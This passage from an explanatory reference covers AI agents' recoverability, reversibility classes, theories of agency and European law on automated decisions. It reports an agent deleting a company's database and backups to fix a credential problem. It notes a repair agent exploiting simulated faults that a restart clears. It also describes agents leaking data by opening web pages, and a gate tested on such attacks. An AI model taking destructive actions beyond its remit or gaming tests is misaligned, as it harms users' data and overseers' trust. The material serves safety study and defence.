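|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped little unless the agent could start again from the original state, because failed repairs tended to leave the system harder to fix. The test covered only 13 problems, but the difference was large. The results on a second benchmark, where STRATUS solved half of 18 problems, are less convincing. In eight of them it exploited simulated faults that disappeared after a restart, which many real faults don't do.

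Chen and colleagues prove that the severity never rises above its starting level in any state "externally visible" to the other agents. The guarantee does not cover customers, who also use the system during the attempt. In one example, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo program returns it to 15. The score could also miss damage that triggers no alert, such as missing customer records. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is hard to guarantee for application data and outside services.

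*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) uses a log to undo actions in reverse order, rather than relying on the language model, which might generate a wrong repair. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with its environment, so that the agent doesn't look for files that no longer exist. It also keeps a memory of earlier attempts, so that the agent is less likely to repeat a mistake. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by whether an agent can roll back their effects, and argues that developers can work out how reversible a task is before it begins.

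Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, each with a suggested rule for when an agent may act:

| Class | Invented example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Read a file | Act |
| Restorable | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Book a room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Remove a colleague's access | Ask every time |
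| Irreversible | Email a document to a stranger | Never act alone |

The two researchers applied these classes to 536 tools that AI agents can use. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. These labels are drafts and quite uncertain. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, he agreed with only 75 and usually chose a more severe class for the rest. In some disagreements, the right class depended on circumstances. For example, closing a browser tab can destroy unfinished text or do no harm, depending on the browser and how the website saves drafts.

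### Disclosure, third parties and lost means of recovery

GoEX's example of an action that can be undone is sending a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, because the software can delete the message. But people who have read the message may still remember it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat a message to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete it. The only effective safeguard is to prevent the disclosure.

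An agent can also disclose private data through an action that looks harmless, such as opening a web page, because the address can carry the data to the page's owner. Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate that, once an agent has read something, requests approval before any action that could send data out. They applied it to recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The gate would have requested approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler gate that did so only before changes. It caught the other 11 because it treated opening web pages as a way to send data. In 1,209 harmless runs, it requested approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler gate. The recordings can't show whether a person would have refused.

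Third parties create a similar problem, because they act on what they see. PocketOS's customers spent a Saturday without their bookings, and restoring the database couldn't undo that. An agent can also lose track of effects outside its control. If software restores an agent to an earlier state after it has paid an invoice, the agent may have no record of the payment and may pay again. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system, ACRFence, that guards against this by keeping a record of irreversible actions when the agent's memory is rolled back.

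Before an agent takes an action, *POLAR* (2026) works out the sequence of steps that would reverse it, and blocks the action if the reversal is too unlikely to succeed. It criticizes STRATUS and similar systems for producing recovery plans that people can check only afterwards.

A recovery plan made beforehand can still fail if the action destroys something the plan needs or blocks access to it. At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, a single command deleted the database and the backups that its owner expected to use. During the Cloudflare outage, many customers couldn't route their traffic elsewhere because the page where they change their settings required a login check that ran on the failed network. Cloudflare's own security systems also kept some engineers from the tools they needed. The company has since built separate emergency access for 18 important services, and in April 2026 more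 than 200 staff practised using it.

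## Whether automatic execution makes an advisory system an agent

Cloudflare's faulty feature file was only a list, yet websites went down within minutes of other software loading it. Nobody would call the file an agent. People do say, though, that a language model becomes an agent once its output goes straight to an executor. They could mean any of three things:

1. The model itself has changed.
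2. The model and its pipeline together act on the world.
3. The model and its pipeline together pursue a goal.

Adding automatic execution usually leaves the model unchanged. In the first phase of Vercel's experiment, the label LOW was a note that engineers could ignore, and in the third it triggered approval of the change. In both phases, the classifier read a pull request and chose between the same two labels. Developers can train a model on the results of its actions, and a model might answer more cautiously if it is told in its prompt that software will execute the answer, but adding an executor doesn't require either.

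It is easier to show that the model and its pipeline act together, because a LOW label can now let code reach the public without a reviewer. They don't need a goal to do this. In the debate that followed Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, a commenter on the forum post *Tools want to become agents* compared a high-frequency trading system to a shotgun rigged to fire when someone opens a door. Both just follow a simple instruction and can do harm with nobody present.

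Vercel's classifier doesn't pursue a goal in any strong sense either. It labels each pull request separately and gets no feedback on whether the change broke the site, so it will repeat a mistake until an engineer rewrites its prompt.

GPT-5's work at the Ginkgo laboratory was different because GPT-5 received the yields and had a target, the lowest cost per gram of protein. If an ingredient reduced the yield in one round, GPT-5 could leave it out of the next. It could have done this without the robots, though more slowly, if technicians had mixed every recipe by hand and typed in the yields. If the robots had run all the plates but nobody had returned the results, they would have used just as much material, and GPT-5 would have learned nothing.

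| Who carries out the output | No results return | Results return, and there is a target |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A driver follows a printed route | Technicians mix GPT-5's recipes by hand and report the yields |
| Software | Vercel's classifier approves a change | Ginkgo's robots run GPT-5's designs |

Further down the table, the output takes effect without a person carrying it out. Further right, the system comes closer to pursuing a goal, because it keeps correcting its course towards the same result. People at OpenAI and Ginkgo still chose that goal, and GPT-5 would presumably have optimized just as hard for the brightest protein or the fastest reaction.

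### Degrees of agency

Researchers mostly treat agency as a matter of degree. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between.
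- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the summary, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. They describe many factory robots as autonomous but without agency, because the robots work in a confined space and affect only the product they are making.

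Adding an executor to an advisory system increases only the directness of its impact. Knight Capital's router acted about as directly as a system can, and it lost over $460 million, but it would rank low on underspecification because programmers had specified each of its steps. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) contrasts chatbots, which often cause harm when users act on their output, with agentic systems, which can cause harm directly. Knight's losses show that very simple software can also cause harm directly.

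*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents on four scales, two of which bear on automatic execution. *Autonomy* is the capacity to act without outside direction, and it ranges from A.0, where the system does only what a person dictates, to A.5, where it needs no oversight. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect an environment. It depends on how much the system can change there and how much that environment matters to people. The paper illustrates efficacy by comparing a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry them out.

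Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort environments into three kinds. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output. In a physical environment, it moves objects without human help. A system whose actions have a limited effect scores E.1 in a simulated environment, E.2 in a mediated one and E.3 in a physical one. The same model can therefore score higher in a different environment, and they note that its profile may vary hugely with its tools and surroundings.

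These categories leave out most of the pipelines in this reference. A stock exchange that accepts orders from software is not a mediated environment, because no person interprets the orders. It isn't a simulation, since the losses are real, and it involves no objects that a machine could pick up. The most sensible repair is probably to group such systems with the physical ones, because in both cases the effects persist and no person stands in the way. On that reading, the two examples compare roughly like this:

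| Criterion | Vercel's classifier | GPT-5's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Directness of impact | High, since a LOW label counts as an approval | Fairly high, though staff load materials and fix problems |
| Underspecification | Low, since the prompt lists the risky kinds of change | High, since GPT-5 finds the recipes itself |
| Goal-directedness | Low | High, with cost per gram as the objective |
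| Long-term planning | None | Some, since each round builds on earlier ones |
| Autonomy | A.1, a single automated task | A.2 or A.3, with people still making important choices |
| Efficacy | E.3 | E.3 |

These scores are judgement calls, but the pattern is fairly clear. The classifier scores at least as high as the laboratory on directness of impact and efficacy, the two measures that depend most on the executor, and lower on the other four.

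"Autonomy" can also mean the extent to which a system relies on its own observations instead of its designer's knowledge. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, cites this definition from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In this sense, removing an approval button adds no autonomy, but sending the system the results of an experiment may add a lot.

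### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way, a test that doesn't depend on scales. A rock may block a pipe very well, but it isn't an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

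```
0.75 x 0.90 + 0.25 x 0.10 = 0.70
```

If the mouse heads left, the chance is 0.30. If the experimenter starts usually putting the cheese on the left instead, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had enough trials to notice will start heading left. This change is evidence that it was going right in order to get the cheese.

Vercel's classifier fails the same test. If someone accidentally swapped the two labels in the surrounding program, so that HIGH approved a change and LOW held it back, the classifier would still label changes to payments HIGH, and the program would approve them. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat, which would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room. But they add that its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat *together with* the process that created it counts as an agent. Vercel's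 engineers would also fix the swapped labels once they noticed.

Unlike a thermostat, a language model can be given a prompt saying that its labels now have the opposite effect, and it might then change its answers. Kenton and colleagues mention that people can easily be informed in ordinary language as one reason that humans reliably pass the test. But Vercel's pipeline never sends the classifier information about what its labels do.

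GPT-5's laboratory passes the test for agency when several rounds are considered together. Its cheapest recipe used guanine in place of a more expensive ingredient. If guanine had stopped the reactions from working, the yields would have shown this, and GPT-5 would very likely have stopped using it. But it could not have adapted within a single round, because the results arrived only after the robots had finished. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a system is an agent can depend on which parts of it one includes, and say that what counts as a decision depends on that choice.

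They also analyse an adviser connected to an executor, in the form of a common design called *actor-critic*. The critic predicts the reward from each possible action, and its only aim is to predict accurately. The actor chooses whichever action has the highest prediction. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 4 for action A and 7 for action B:

1. The actor carries out B, and the real reward is 2.
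2. The critic lowers its prediction for B to 2.
3. The actor now carries out A.

In an actor-critic system, the critic is trained only to make accurate estimates and the actor only follows its advice, but together they move towards higher rewards. Kenton and colleagues show that modelling the critic as the only decision-maker leads standard methods of analysis to what they call an incorrect conclusion, that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward. Karnofsky argued that Google Maps has no reason to trick its user because it isn't trying to maximise anything. He may be right about the part that calculates, but we can conclude little from this about a system that also executes the advice and receives a stream of results.

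### Competition and the human step

Karnofsky hoped that programmers would keep AI systems as tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will prevent this, partly because including a human slows the process down. It uses chess as an example. When grandmasters first teamed up with computers, they chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help by preparing the opening moves.

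The essay's other argument is that agents become more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect. In the laboratory, for example, GPT-5 used each round's yields to decide what to test next. The essay adds that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose not to act. This assumes that the agent has learned when to do nothing, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database to fix a mismatched credential had not learned this.

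Removing the human step saves a company more time when that step takes up a larger share of the total. At Ginkgo, a plate incubated for about 20 hours. If a chemist spent an hour checking each design first, the cycle would take 21 hours, and removing her check would shorten it by only about 5%. At Vercel, the average merge took 29 hours, and much of that seems to have been spent waiting for reviewers. So the pressure to remove human checks is probably weakest in laboratories that run slow experiments, though labour costs would still give them some reason to do it.

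The evidence from other companies is mixed. Within a few months, Interactive Brokers stopped requiring approval of every AI order, as the essay would predict. But the share of code repositories that merge all changes from agents without review has fallen. The essay says companies might keep people involved because of regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk that many systems fail together, though it predicts that the pressure to remove people will continue.

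*Tools want to become agents* argues that if somebody asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve almost any goal, that plan would be to turn the tool into an agent, because the tool is one of the most useful resources available. The plan might not include this step explicitly, but only ensure that people always follow the tool's advice, which has nearly the same effect.

One commenter objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that a tool instructed to do one finite task and stop would violate its instructions by creating an agent that keeps acting. The reply was that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but carrying out the plan could still turn the tool into an agent. Both points seem correct, and which matters more depends on whether people read the plan before they follow it.

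In the accidents in this reference, people connected the executors themselves, usually to save time. None of the accidents began with a model recommending that it be made an agent. Another commenter came closer to what happened by asking how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time." For example, GitHub's auto-merge saves a click, and Terraform's `-auto-approve` saves a few seconds of typing.

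### Systems designed only to predict

Some researchers still think prediction can be kept separate from action. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. They are mainly worried about future systems that deceive people or resist being switched off.

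"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" describes three pillars of agency. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, *goal-directedness* is its preference for some outcomes over others, and *intelligence* is its ability to acquire and use knowledge. A system needs all three to pose the danger the paper describes. The proposed Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals and very few affordances, since it could only return a probability. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it would always give the same answer to the same question.

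On their account, a classifier has a preference if it gives twice as much weight to one class, but not if it was trained only for accuracy. By that standard, Vercel's classifier has a slight preference, because the engineers tuned it to err towards HIGH. It can do little to act on this preference, since it processes one pull request at a time and has no memory.

A system that only predicts can help to control one that acts. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a program that proposes to deploy a software patch. The predictor estimates the probability of harm, and ordinary code compares this with a limit. If the limit is 1%, the code allows a patch with an estimated 0.2% chance of causing an outage and blocks one with a 4% chance. In principle, this would be a better gate than Vercel's because it would assess what a change is likely to do instead of what type of change it is. *AI Safety* argues that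 such a predictor would still need independent verification and operational controls around it.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could easily turn their system into an agent. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have other software carry out the answers, and include the new observations in the next question. They warn that people might do this by accident as well as on purpose. Tallinn had told Karnofsky much the same thing 14 years earlier. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the predictor to block harmful questions and answers. They also propose legislation and treaties, because they don't believe technical measures are enough.

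The Ginkgo project used most of that recipe, with GPT-5 in place of a Scientist AI. GPT-5 designed experiments to make protein cheaply, and robots ran them. The system that Bengio and colleagues describe would also propose experiments and learn from the results, but it would choose the experiments that reduce uncertainty most, and people would perform or simulate them. This keeps a person between the proposal and the experiment, though that person might do little more than load the machine.

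In a follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a system can predict what an agent will do without being an agent itself, provided that its training never rewards a prediction for its effects. At a company like Vercel, engineers who correct a wrong label would be rewarding accuracy. If they instead kept whichever version of the prompt led to the fastest merges, they would be selecting for consequences, and might end up with a classifier that labels too many changes LOW.

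Any agency the system needs would come from separate code that people can inspect, with the predictor acting as a check on it. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but they state that this doesn't prevent anyone from using the predictor in an agentic system. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It would therefore offer little reassurance about accidents like those in this reference, most of which involved a mistake and no hidden goal. The design is also incomplete, since the paper sets out requirements for preparing the training data but no finished method.

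Even a system that only predicts can change the outcome it predicts. Bengio and colleagues mention election forecasts that influence voters. Similarly, a low credit score can contribute to the missed payment it predicts, because the borrower may have to take a more expensive loan.

### Two tests in European law

Lawmakers have had to decide when a machine's output counts as more than advice, and two areas of European law give different answers.

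MiFID II, the EU directive on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines details of an order "with limited or no human intervention". These details include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only pass finished orders to an exchange.

This definition depends on what the software does. Knight Capital's router would have qualified if it had operated in the EU, because it set the timing and size of child orders. Citigroup's mistaken sale also involved algorithmic trading, because software determined how to divide the basket up over the day, even though a trader had entered it. But a program that recommends a purchase seems to fall outside the definition if a trader enters and manages the order herself, even if she follows every recommendation.

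The EU's Court of Justice considered a case of this second kind in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other companies. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a low score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained only in outline. It argued that the details were a trade secret, and that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

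Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA's calculation of a credit score is itself such a decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every instance.

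The judges wanted to close a gap in the applicant's right to an explanation. If the bank alone had made a decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain because it had not decided anything.

In this case no software needs to execute the output. A bank employee can read the score, type the refusal and sign the letter, and the score may still count as an automated decision because of how much she relies on it. Article 22 applies only to decisions about people, so it wouldn't cover a code merge or a database deletion, but one can borrow its reasoning. With invented examples, the two tests give these results:

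| Arrangement | Does software set or handle the order? | Does a person rely heavily on the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Software chooses a trade and sends the order | Yes | Nobody reads it |
| A trader rejects half of a program's suggestions and enters the rest | No | No |
| A trader enters every suggestion without reading it | No | Yes |

The trader who enters every trade the system recommends is like a person who clicks "approve" by reflex. A regulator can usually tell from a system's design whether software places the orders, but finding out whether a person relies on advice is much harder, because a high approval rate is as ambiguous here as it was for Claude Code's permission prompts. It would be better to change the advice and see whether the trader's decisions change too, which is how Anthropic measured its agent's influence on the 50 analysts. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test,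 applied to the person who receives the advice.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in British law. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Signing every refusal without reading it would probably not count as meaningful involvement. The act is more permissive than Article 22 in other ways. It allows most solely automated decisions if the company informs people and lets them contest the result, but sets stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

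In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the EU version as a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. Under the draft, a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. But the draft doesn't redefine "decision", so the SCHUFA ruling would presumably still apply to scores that others rely on heavily.
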